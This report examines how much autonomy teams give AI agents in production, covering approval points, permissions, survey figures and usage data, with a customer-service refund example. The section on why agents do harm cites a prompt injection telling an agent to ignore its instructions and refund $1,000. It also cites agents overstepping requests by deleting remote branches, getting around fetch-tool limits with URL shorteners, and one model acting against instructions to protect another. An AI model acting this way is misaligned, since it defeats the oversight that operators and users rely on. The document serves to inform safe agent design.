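# Human approval and oversight of AI agents in production: how much autonomy teams grant, and why

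## What an approval point is and what it can stop

Human oversight of AI agents means deciding which actions an AI system may take alone, which need a person's consent, and which it may never take. An agent here is an AI model that works towards a goal by choosing and using tools over several steps. A chatbot that only answers questions can mislead its reader, but an agent can also delete a file, move money or write to a customer, so the company running it has to decide in advance which of those actions it can take without human review. The simplest way to control these actions is an approval point, where the agent must stop until someone consents. Much of the published engineering work is on coding agents, which write and run software, but approval points are easier to follow in customer service, where the actions are familiar.

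### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs an agent to answer its customers. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop's software passes the message to the model, along with the refund policy and a list of tools: one finds an order, one issues a refund, and one sends an email. The model outputs a tool call, a short structured text that specifies a single action for the software to take. This one names the order-finding tool and gives the order number. The model only produces this text; the software runs the search and returns the result, which shows that one $60 kettle was delivered nine days ago and paid for by card. The model then produces a second tool call, for a $60 refund to the same card. The software issues the refund and returns a confirmation, the model calls the email tool to tell the customer, and the run ends.

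*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that engineers build around language models, describes the same cycle in general terms: the agent perceives, retrieves, plans, acts, observes and repeats. Nothing in the cycle guarantees that it ends, so live systems cap the number of steps, the cost and the time. One ordinary ending, according to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, is a reply from the model that contains no tool call.

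An approval point comes after the model chooses a tool call and before the software runs it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the manual for its agent-building toolkit, gives the example of a support agent about to cancel an order. The toolkit records the call instead of running it and pauses the run. The application then asks someone to approve or reject the call, and the same run resumes from its saved state. If the decision takes days, the application can store that state so that the agent still has everything it had learned about the order.

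In the kettle case a person could come in at any of five places.

| Step in the run | What it changes | Where a person could come in |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the message | Nothing | An employee takes over if the request is unclear |
| It searches for the order | Nothing, though the agent now holds personal data | An employee approves the search if the sender's name does not match the order |
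| It issues the refund | $60 leaves the shop | An employee approves the amount and the recipient before the call runs |
| It emails the customer | The customer has a written statement from the shop | An employee approves the text |
| It finishes | Nothing more | An employee reads the record of the run |

An employee who had to give approval at every row would be doing most of the job by hand. The shop has to choose which rows require approval, and that choice depends partly on what a person can still prevent at each one.

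### Before, during and afterwards

Approval before an action is the only one of these checks that can stop a wrong refund from going out. But the customer has to wait until an employee gets to the request.

Supervision during the work means that a person follows the run and can interrupt it, or that the software brings in a person when something looks wrong, which engineers call escalation. OpenAI recommends escalation when the agent keeps failing, for instance after several attempts to understand what a customer wants, and when it is about to do something high-risk, such as authorizing a large refund. A supervisor who only watches is more likely to stop a second wrong refund than the first, because a refund call can finish before anyone has read it.

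Review afterwards means reading the record of what the agent did. It limits the damage only as far as the action is reversible, meaning that its effects can be fully and easily undone. A wrong delivery address is reversible until the parcel leaves. A refund is much less so, because the shop has to ask the customer for the money back. In coding, a bad edit is easy to find and undo because version control systems store earlier states of the program. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as the reason for letting the company's coding agent edit project files without a check.

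A delay can give other kinds of work some of the same protection. Zhou and colleagues describe a kind of review in which the agent acts but its results wait for inspection before the system commits them. A shop that pays refunds once a day could do this by letting an employee remove any refund from the list before the payments go out.

### Approval and permission

A permission is a rule or credential that determines what an agent can do, whatever the agent decides. An approval point leaves the action possible but holds it until someone approves it. If the shop's payment system rejects any refund above $100 from the agent, a call for $1,000 returns an error, even if a tired employee would have approved it. With an approval point instead, the $1,000 goes out as soon as someone clicks the button. Sandboxes, the enclosed environments that limit which files and systems an agent can touch, count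 as permissions. A line in the agent's instructions, such as "never refund more than $100", influences what the model chooses, but it is neither a permission nor an approval point, because the software will still run the call if the model requests a larger refund.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) builds this separation into a design for whole applications. The developer specifies which tools each agent may use and, separately, where the agent must ask a human. In the paper's sample file, a writing agent has the tool for saving notes but must get consent before each use, while a research agent in the same application does not have the tool.

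The layer that enforces these rules can respond to a tool call in four ways. For refunds, it can allow the order search, block a refund to a card that did not pay for the order, or "sanitize" a $600 refund on a $60 kettle by cutting the amount to the order total. It can also escalate a case that the policy leaves unclear. Only escalation takes up an employee's time, which is a good reason to write rules for the cases they can settle before designing an approval screen.

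An approval also doesn't have to come from a person. Luo and Leon-Garcia ran their prototype 50 times on each of three applications, and a script approved every request so that the runs could finish. That is a reasonable way to test the pause, but it shows that the pause can work as designed without anyone judging the request. OpenAI's manual likewise lets "a person or policy" give the answer, and some teams use a reviewer model, a second AI model that approves or refuses requests in a person's place.

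An approval point on the refund tool does not stop an agent from issuing store credit or editing the order database instead, if it can also do those things. Agents do find such routes. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models used URL-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages. OpenAI advises teams to put checks next to the tool that causes the effect, because some checks on the agents themselves run only for the first or last agent in a chain.

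An agent can do harm without calling a tool, for example by wrongly telling a customer that the shop never refunds cracked kettles. Approvals in OpenAI's toolkit apply to tool calls, so a separate automatic check has to cover the final reply.

### Why an agent might do harm

Anthropic's engineers give four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- It exceeds what the user wanted. A user asked for a clean-up of "old branches", which are parallel versions of a program, and the agent issued a delete command for branches on the remote server when the user may have meant only the local ones.
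- It makes an honest mistake. The agent takes a database for a test copy, say, when other people are using it.
- It falls for a prompt injection: instructions that an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads, to turn it from its user's task. The sample attack in OpenAI's guide is a customer message that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000.
- It pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic's alignment researchers give the example of a model that acts against its user's instructions to protect another model.

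The evidence for these causes is uneven. Anthropic's engineers keep an internal incident log and attribute several incidents to the first cause, including an attempt to change the structure of a live database and the upload of an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In October 2026 Anthropic added cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, with minimal real-world effect. The engineers wrote that they did not currently see the model pursuing goals of its own in practice. When Anthropic assessed four more serious incidents from security tests in September 2026, it found recklessness but no evidence "of goals beyond the assigned task".

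This is one developer's judgement of its own models, and the engineers' log comes from coding work. The mix is probably different in a shop, where strangers write to a support agent all day and some of them stand to gain money by misleading it.

An approval point can stop an action from any of the four causes, because a refusal blocks the action whatever produced it. But the approver needs different information in each case. To notice that an agent has gone beyond the original request, the approver has to see that request beside the proposed action. Honest mistakes are harder to catch, because the approval request may repeat the agent's error. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a shared computing cluster. That job could have been someone else's, but an approver who saw only "cancel job" would have had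 no reason to object. For the injected refund, showing the $60 order total next to the $1,000 refund might be enough. If an agent had a goal of its own, its explanation would be unreliable, so the approver would do better to judge the action itself.

### Autonomy by action, tool and task

The refund agent's autonomy can differ from one action to the next. The shop might let it search for orders freely and issue $20 refunds under an allow rule, a setting that lets a named kind of action run without approval. The same agent might need approval for an $80 refund and have no access to payroll. Zhou and colleagues treat autonomy as a setting of the software around the model, "adjustable per task, per tool, and per organizational policy".

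Developers can set approval rules for individual calls as well as for whole tools. With OpenAI's toolkit, a developer can require approval for every use of a tool or write a small function that determines from each call's details whether approval is needed. In OpenAI's sample code, the function requires review when a subject line contains the word "refund". The need for approval also depends on the task. A $20 refund is minor in one conversation, but it matters much more when the agent is working through 5,000 orders after a product recall, because its decision can affect many more people, records or systems. Engineers call this reach the blast radius.

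The idea of an approval point is older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. In the version now commonly used, the computer acts only with approval at level five, gives a person limited time to veto at level six, and acts first and reports afterwards at level seven. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out that the original table covered "a single elemental decisive step" and that later researchers extended it to whole systems. They add that autonomy is a relation between a machine and a task in a given situation.

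*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence that steps differ this much. It tested three 2025 models on simulated airline and retail customer service. It separated steps that change something, such as a refund or a cancelled booking, from those that only look something up, and compared each run with a successful run of the same task. Depending on the model, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 55 to 92% in retail and by 87 to 96% for the airline, while each extra or missing look-up cut them by 1 to 19%. Changes made up only 14 to 18% of all steps in the runs counted, so an agent that asks for approval only before a change would interrupt about one step in six.

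That contrast comes partly from the test, which scores a run largely by the final state of the database. A needless look-up doesn't change the database, even if it exposes a stranger's address. The result supports setting autonomy action by action, but it doesn't show that reading data is harmless.

What an approval point can stop also depends on who gives consent. With Cuadron and colleagues' safeguard, that is the customer, played in these tests by another AI model. In the kettle example, this would catch a wrong order number or a misread request. It would not catch a customer who broke the kettle at home, because that customer will say yes.

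## How much autonomy teams grant

Most teams that run agents in live systems let them work alone for short stretches and on low-risk actions, and bring in a person for the rest. Users of coding agents grant more autonomy. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began with the approval checks switched off. The evidence comes from surveys of people who build or manage agents and from usage data that Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their own products.

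### Steps before a person comes in

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. Their main figures come from the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Finance, technology and corporate services were the most common fields, so coding dominates this survey less than it does most data on agents.

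Of the 60 people who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent runs about ten steps or fewer before a person has to intervene, and 47% said fewer than five. The paper gives the first result as "at most 10 steps" in its summary but "fewer than 10" later. The questionnaire offered "four or fewer" and "ten or fewer" as answers, which supports "at most".

The 68% comes from a question about how many steps or cycles can run "until user input is required". That input can be an approval, an answer to a question or the next request. For example, a support agent that looks up an order, replies and waits for the customer's response has run very few steps, but nobody has approved anything. The 68% is therefore good evidence that deployed agents often hand control back, but weaker evidence that someone checks what they did.

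In 16 of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, the developers had fixed the order of the agent's work in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks. It completes each step alone but cannot change the sequence. Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent moves programs to newer versions of the software they depend on, and it works only in a sandbox, where automated tests check the result.

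About half of the surveyed systems (52%) mainly serve the company's own employees, which interviewed teams described as a way to limit the harm from errors. Another 40% serve outside customers, and the rest serve other software. Pan and colleagues found that agents ran for more steps when the sample also included prototypes and research systems, and they conclude that teams tighten the limits before release. That is plausible, but the survey compared different systems over the same few months, so the prototypes with the most autonomy may instead never reach customers.

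Pan and colleagues recruited participants through their professional networks and events for people who build agents, so the sample leaves out companies that don't discuss their agents. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 points in either direction on the 68%. Pan and colleagues offer the results as qualitative evidence "rather than as fixed prevalence estimates". Many of the interviewed teams were using models that are now old, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3.

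### Human involvement in Anthropic's traffic

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at what agents did instead of asking their builders. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made between late 2025 and early 2026 through its public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. Claude then graded each call using the surrounding instructions and conversation.

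By Claude's estimate, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person was involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

Anthropic's staff checked some of the grading by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The 73% is therefore an upper bound on human involvement, and at least about a quarter of the calls ran with nobody visibly involved. Customers may have reviewed the agent's output from some of those calls later in their own systems, which Anthropic can't see.

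The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls in this sample, and the share depends heavily on the kind of work. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may make hundreds of separate calls to read and edit files in one task. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. In the kettle example, that email and the refund made up two of the three tool calls, so a shop that used 0.8% to estimate its own exposure would greatly underestimate it.

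People were less involved in complex work. Claude classified 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having human involvement, compared with 67% of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this may be because approving every step becomes impractical as tasks get longer, and because experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks. More complex tasks are not necessarily riskier, however, since a mistake in a compiler may be harmless while a mistake in a one-line change to a payment rule can be expensive.

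These figures describe one company's customers, and agents built on other models may behave differently. The sample also mixes real work with tests, and Anthropic believes many of the riskiest calls came from security evaluations.

### What coding users allow

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in its own coding agent, Claude Code, and see whether the user has switched approvals off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

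These experienced users are unusual. The analysis covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Users who disliked giving the agent so much freedom may have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions. The figures still reflect deliberate choices, because Claude Code at the time required approval for each action unless the user changed the settings.

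Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer directly. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules allow more than they seem to. Anthropic reports that 5% let the agent run any shell command, and another 43% let it run any program through an interpreter such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data to a website, so a rule that allows any Python program allows nearly everything. If both percentages refer to all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote an allow rule wrote one this broad.

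In the same data, 62% of users had at some point turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The checks were off from the start in 25% of interactive sessions. This figure can't be compared directly with the 40% in the February study, because it covers users of every level of experience and counts only how a session began, and a user can change the mode at any time.

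When researchers ask developers about their limits, the answers are stricter. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, nearly all (98.1%) were more comfortable granting access that only lets an agent read. Most said they would never grant some kinds of access:

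- 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data.
- 58.9% would never give it access to email or other personal information.
- 56.1% would never grant root access, which means full control of the machine.

Fewer (23.4%) ruled out deletion altogether. About a fifth approve requests by default, and a similar share want to be asked every time.

Salerno and colleagues recruited their respondents through industry contacts and social media, and those respondents are not the people in Anthropic's data. Still, the two results together suggest that someone who would never approve a request to read a password file may already have allowed it by letting an agent run Python, because a Python program can open that file without a separate request unless a sandbox prevents it. How much autonomy a team has granted is therefore best judged by reading its settings files as well as asking the team.

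Settings have since become a weaker guide to what users want, because a session may now run without human approvals even if the user never changed the settings. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began to make auto mode, in which a reviewer model checks the agent's actions, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same default for most of its other apps on those plans. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first. Auto mode also disregards the very broad allow rules.

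### How long agents run

Anthropic measures the length of a "turn", which begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median length was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and then declined somewhat.

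*SWE-chat* (2026) provides an independent check on the shorter turns, using real coding sessions collected from open-source developers. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and nine in ten ended within 90 seconds. The two datasets' medians differ by a factor of two, perhaps because their users differ, but long unattended runs are rare in both.

Short turns can still add up to a lot of work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently reached about 71 hours in an average day, counting the hours of simultaneous agents separately. Customers used Codex much less intensively. In the week before June 11, about two-thirds of users at outside organizations never ran two agents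 at once, compared with 10.7% of users at OpenAI.

The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours also rose, from 2.1% to 25.6%, with most of the increase in 2026. An automated classifier estimated those hours from a small sample of users who had agreed to share their data.

These figures don't show how often agents asked for approval. An agent that ran for two hours may have stopped to ask twenty times, or never. But running several agents at once limits how closely anyone can supervise them, because nobody can follow five streams of commands line by line. In that week in June, 28.6% of OpenAI's users had five or more agents working at the same moment.

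### Outside coding

Evidence from other fields comes mostly from surveys and suggests more caution. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported in April 2026 that 53% of organizations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and have people review higher-risk actions. Another 24% keep a person involved in most tasks, and 13% described their agents as fully autonomous.

APMdigest reports a similar pattern from a survey by Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring IT systems. Thirteen percent of organizations used fully autonomous agents and 23% used only agents that people supervise, which leaves nearly two-thirds in between. Some of these organizations may still be working out how much autonomy to allow, rather than having chosen a middle position. Dynatrace itself reports that 45% cited difficulty defining when agents need approval as an obstacle.

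By their own account, financial firms have moved quickly. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 340 IT and security professionals between January and March 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 62% of financial firms had deployed agents, with customer service among the main uses, and 93% of those firms had given the agents some autonomy. That 93% could include firms whose agents only look up balances as well as firms whose agents move money.

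The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% involved fully autonomous decision-making, but it counted every kind of AI, not only agents. The 2026 edition covers agents, and its results are due by the end of the year, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026).

Health care has individual examples but no comparable counts. In Anthropic's February sample, one group of tool calls retrieved medical records that users had requested. On scales from 1 to 10, Claude rated these calls 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy on average, meaning the agents were mostly following explicit instructions. Automatic meeting reminders scored 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy. Agents that sorted customer service requests also scored above 6 for autonomy, and agents that traded cryptocurrency scored 7.7,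 although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. The scores are useful only for comparing one group with another, and no field outside software supplied more than a few percent of the calls.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a more precise example of the middle position, a scientific computing platform whose agents can edit files in a user's workflow and data folders without asking. The agents need the user's confirmation to submit any workflow for processing. They also need it to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because such a write could change their own permissions. The developers also defined an "autopilot" level without confirmations, but as of November 2026 they had not moved any class of action to it.

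Some surveys from the second half of 2026 report far higher numbers, but they measure what leaders would allow or what they expect. Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* (2026) covers a survey by Caylent, a cloud services company, in which 98% of enterprise leaders said they would let agents change live systems autonomously under specific conditions. The guardrails they wanted included approval gates. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) found that 61% of leaders expect most agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them.

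VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) surveyed 157 enterprises about releasing changes to their agents. Of these, 34% already let changes to low-risk agents go live after passing automated tests alone, and another 33% plan to within twelve months. These figures concern approval before release, so a company could release a support agent this way and still require an employee to approve every refund.

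### Why the figures do not fit on one scale

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without its user's involvement, and treats it as a choice separate from the agent's capability. Logs do not record that choice directly, so each study counts something related to it.

The refund agent shows how much these counts can differ. It makes three tool calls in perhaps fifteen seconds, so it looks tightly restricted when measured by steps or minutes. But without an approval point, it pays out the shop's money without anyone's consent.

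Now suppose the shop requires an employee to approve each refund, which is one of the agent's three calls. Later the developers have the agent make 17 more look-ups before it proposes a refund, to read the policy and the customer's history. The share of calls that an employee approves drops from 33% to 5%, and the number of steps before the approval rises from one to 18. By both measures the agent has become much more autonomous, although an employee still approves every refund.

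| Measure | Example | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 68% of deployed agents run at most ten (Pan and colleagues) | Steps until the agent needs input from its user | Developers can divide the same work into more or fewer steps |
| Minutes | The median turn lasts 45 seconds (Anthropic) | Time until the agent stops for any reason | A faster model finishes sooner with the same freedom |
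| Share of actions | A person is involved in 73% of tool calls (Anthropic) | Calls with signs of a person in the surrounding text | Many harmless calls can hide a few serious ones |
| Settings | 25% of sessions begin with checks off (Anthropic) | The mode at the start of a session | A sandbox may still limit what the agent can do |
| Survey labels | 13% of organizations report full autonomy (Cloud Security Alliance) | How respondents describe their own agents | Two companies can mean different things by the same label |

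Even "the share of actions approved" can mean either the share of all actions that go to a person, as in the refund example, or the share of requests that the person approves. Claude Code users approve 97% of the requests they see, but that figure excludes actions already permitted by an allow rule.

Figures in hours can also be confusing, because some measure how long the agent runs and others how long a person would take to do the same task. Anthropic compares its longest turns, about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, with an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The model may finish such a task much faster than a person, so a 42-minute turn could contain a five-hour task. The eight-hour tasks in the Codex study are also measured by how long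 a person would take.

Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable but still concludes that users give models less freedom than the models can handle. Its internal data partly support this conclusion. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But those employees know the product unusually well, and a team could not safely hand over a task without review if the model completes it half the time.

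A team that wants to compare itself with others would learn most from counting how many of the actions that are hard to undo went ahead without a person's approval. Anthropic comes closest to this when it plots risk against autonomy for each group of tool calls. Only a few groups score high on both.

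## Why teams stop short of full autonomy

Teams limit their agents' autonomy mainly because they cannot show quickly and cheaply enough that the agents' work is correct. An agent may make too many mistakes, or the team may have no good way of measuring how many it makes. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a team that can't check the results still won't know when it can safely stop reviewing the agent's work.

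### What developers say

The fullest account of why teams stop short of full autonomy comes from 20 interviews by Pan and colleagues. The developers they interviewed had deployed agents they did not consider fully reliable. They restricted the agents and had people check whatever the restrictions did not cover.

The most common reason was incomplete testing, which came up in at least seven of the 20 cases. To test an agent on personnel questions, for example, a company has to write the questions and correct answers itself, and experts review the agent's output in the meantime. In at least five cases, errors increased as tasks became more complex, particularly when the agent had to combine different kinds of data. In at least five, older software and the security and compliance rules around it restricted what the agent could do or where the team could use it. These groups overlap, and a human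 resources agent appears in all three.

Many results are also slow to check. Code is an exception, because a developer can run automatic tests on it within minutes. The agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval is a more typical case. If it leaves out a test result the insurer wanted, the request may still look complete, and the team learns of the mistake only when the approval is late or money is lost. No public set of such cases existed for testing the agent, so the team spent months gathering and labeling its own. In production, a second model scores its confidence in each answer. Experts review the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

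Another team runs an operations agent that recommends fixes for live computer systems, and its engineers carry them out. This is stricter than requiring approval, because an engineer has to make the fix and not just consent to it, though the engineer can still follow a wrong diagnosis. Pan and colleagues list this case under both errors that grow with complexity and old systems that are hard to connect. The team also keeps older models running beside newer ones, because a new model can break a workflow that developers built around the old one. So the team can't simply switch to a better model when one comes out and loosen the limits.

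Engineers gave these reasons, and lawyers or managers might give others. In the accompanying survey, 38% of respondents ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their biggest challenge, against 17% for compliance and user trust and 3% for governance. Only 29 people answered, so the 3% is one person, and the question was about building agents, not about limiting them. Some limits have little to do with safety, such as the caps several teams put on the number of steps to keep response times down.

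### How errors add up over a long task

Developers worry about long tasks because the chance of failure grows with the number of steps. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, and one failure spoils the task, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a ten-step task succeeds 90% of the time and a fifty-step task 61%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
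|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 1% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The agent would need to succeed at 99.8% of steps to complete fifty steps 90% of the time, which means making about one error in 475 steps instead of one in 100. A team that tested only individual steps would need thousands of trials to tell those two error rates apart with any confidence.

Regular checks can raise the success rate. Suppose a person reviews the work after every ten steps and finds and repairs 80% of the errors. Each group of ten steps then ends correctly 98% of the time, and all five groups do so 91% of the time, up from 61%. The gain depends on the assumed 80% repair rate, and a reviewer who approves everything would leave the figure at 61%.

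The formula underestimates the success rate of agents that notice and correct their own errors. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* by Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) describes a customer asking about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database listed as one word. Three models searched for the name with a space, found nothing and reported that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched by product name instead. If an agent corrects half of its errors, a 1% error rate per step becomes 0.5%, and a fifty-step task succeeds 78% of the time.

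Errors are also correlated. Suppose an agent fails on 0.1% of steps in nine tasks out of ten, but on 9.1% of steps in the tenth, because it has misunderstood a policy that applies there. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, and it completes 86% of fifty-step tasks, but it almost always fails the hard ones. Checking every tenth step would waste most of the reviewers' time, so the team would do better to find out which tasks are hard and send those to a person.

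Some steps also matter more than others. In Cuadron and colleagues' customer service tests, a needless look-up did far less damage than a needless change. The table therefore illustrates the risk of long tasks, but it is a poor basis for choosing a step limit. A team can get a better estimate by running whole tasks and counting how many end correctly.

### Whether the models are good enough

Teams may limit agents' autonomy today because models are still too unreliable, because teams haven't caught up with what models can already do, or because people can only check and answer for so much work. If reliability is the obstacle, limits should loosen as models improve. If teams are lagging, limits should loosen as they gain experience, even without better models. If people's capacity is the obstacle, limits should loosen only where checking becomes easier or somebody accepts responsibility for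 unchecked work.

Ritchie and colleagues at Surge AI argue for the first explanation. They gave models 150 customer support tasks in the company's simulated online computer shop, with no limit on tool calls. The best model of December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them. They conclude that the ten-step limits in Pan and colleagues' survey reflect real gaps in what models can do.

Weaker models failed by passing the wrong values to tools or skipping a necessary search. When stronger models failed, it was mostly because they missed an obvious inference. One customer asked for a graphics card and added, "My name under my account should be set to Sarah Kim." The customer was explaining how to find the account, but GPT-5 took the sentence as an instruction to change the name on it. Restricting the agent's permissions would not have prevented this if it was still allowed to edit customer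 records, but an employee who saw the message beside the proposed change would probably have stopped it.

Still, the test doesn't show that teams set step limits at the right point, because Ritchie and colleagues did not vary the number of steps before a person stepped in. The models it tested are also a year old. Newer ones are much better at many tasks, but still not good at everything a company might want to delegate. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. That work is mostly research and analysis, which is harder to specify than a refund, so the result is weak evidence about routine customer service.

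Unreliability is a real reason to limit agents' autonomy, especially on work that calls for judgement. But it doesn't explain why teams with access to the same models grant such different amounts of it.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic argues that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". It cites the contrast between METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 and the length of turns in Claude Code, as well as the falling number of interventions by its own employees. It also notes that the longest turns grew steadily in late 2025 instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were still catching up with abilities the models already had.

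The steady growth in turn length is weak evidence of how much freedom users grant. Anthropic mentions other possible causes, such as product improvements and more ambitious tasks. Turn length also depends on the agent, which often stops by itself, so turns can be short even when a user grants complete freedom. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of Claude's stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 12% were to ask for missing passwords or access.

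METR's results are harder to compare, because they are expressed in hours but measure difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and measures how its success rate changes with the time people needed. The model's own running time isn't counted, and it can exceed the human time if the agent has to wait for a slow test. Subtracting a turn length from a time horizon therefore doesn't give the amount of unused autonomy.

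METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that public models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. METR's original plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If coding agents could already handle more autonomy in February than users gave them, that gap has probably widened, unless users have loosened their limits equally fast.

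But a time horizon assumes a success rate of only 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of nearly five hours. As a rough estimate, if its risk of failure were the same for each hour of human work, it would succeed 90% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 45 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about four minutes.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found a less regular relationship. Among tasks that take a human 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty for the AI barely rose with length, but beyond 30 minutes it rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The four-minute figure falls in the range where difficulty barely changes, so a team should not use it as a limit.

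The time horizons are also uncertain. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative analysis. But a consistent error in the human task times, as large as the normal differences between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from about two to eleven hours.

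A larger objection is that the tasks differ from ordinary work. In one of METR's tests of judgement, described by Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is arguing against forecasts of rapid progress, and the extrapolated horizons are not METR's own measurements, but a gap that large would account for much of the apparent overhang.

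Anthropic's argument is most convincing for programming tasks with good automatic tests, where models have improved fastest and failures are easy to detect. It is much weaker for an agent that handles insurance claims, because real-world consequences are a large part of why a team limits such an agent, and METR's tasks have none, as Anthropic acknowledges.

### Who can check the work and answer for it

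Model quality does not easily explain how much autonomy one team in Pan and colleagues' study gave its agent. It was the only team that let its agent explore freely, and it had a sandbox and automatic tests that showed whether each software migration had worked. The study's entry for that work describes an open-source model that the developers had trained further on the company's own hardware. Most other teams used the best commercial models available and restricted them more tightly. The agent with the most freedom may therefore have run on one of the less capable models. This is uncertain because the study groups similar cases under one label, so the free exploration and the open-source model could come from different systems.

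This fits the view that people's capacity to check an agent's work limits its autonomy. Anthropic qualifies its own results by noting that verifying an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort, which could slow the growth of trust. When checking the work takes the same expertise as doing it, the time of experts such as doctors remains scarce even if the agent rarely errs. Suppose a nurse reads all 100 insurance requests that an agent prepares in a day. If the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the nurse corrects one request instead of ten but still has to read all 100. A better model saves most of the reading time only if the clinic lets some requests go out unread.

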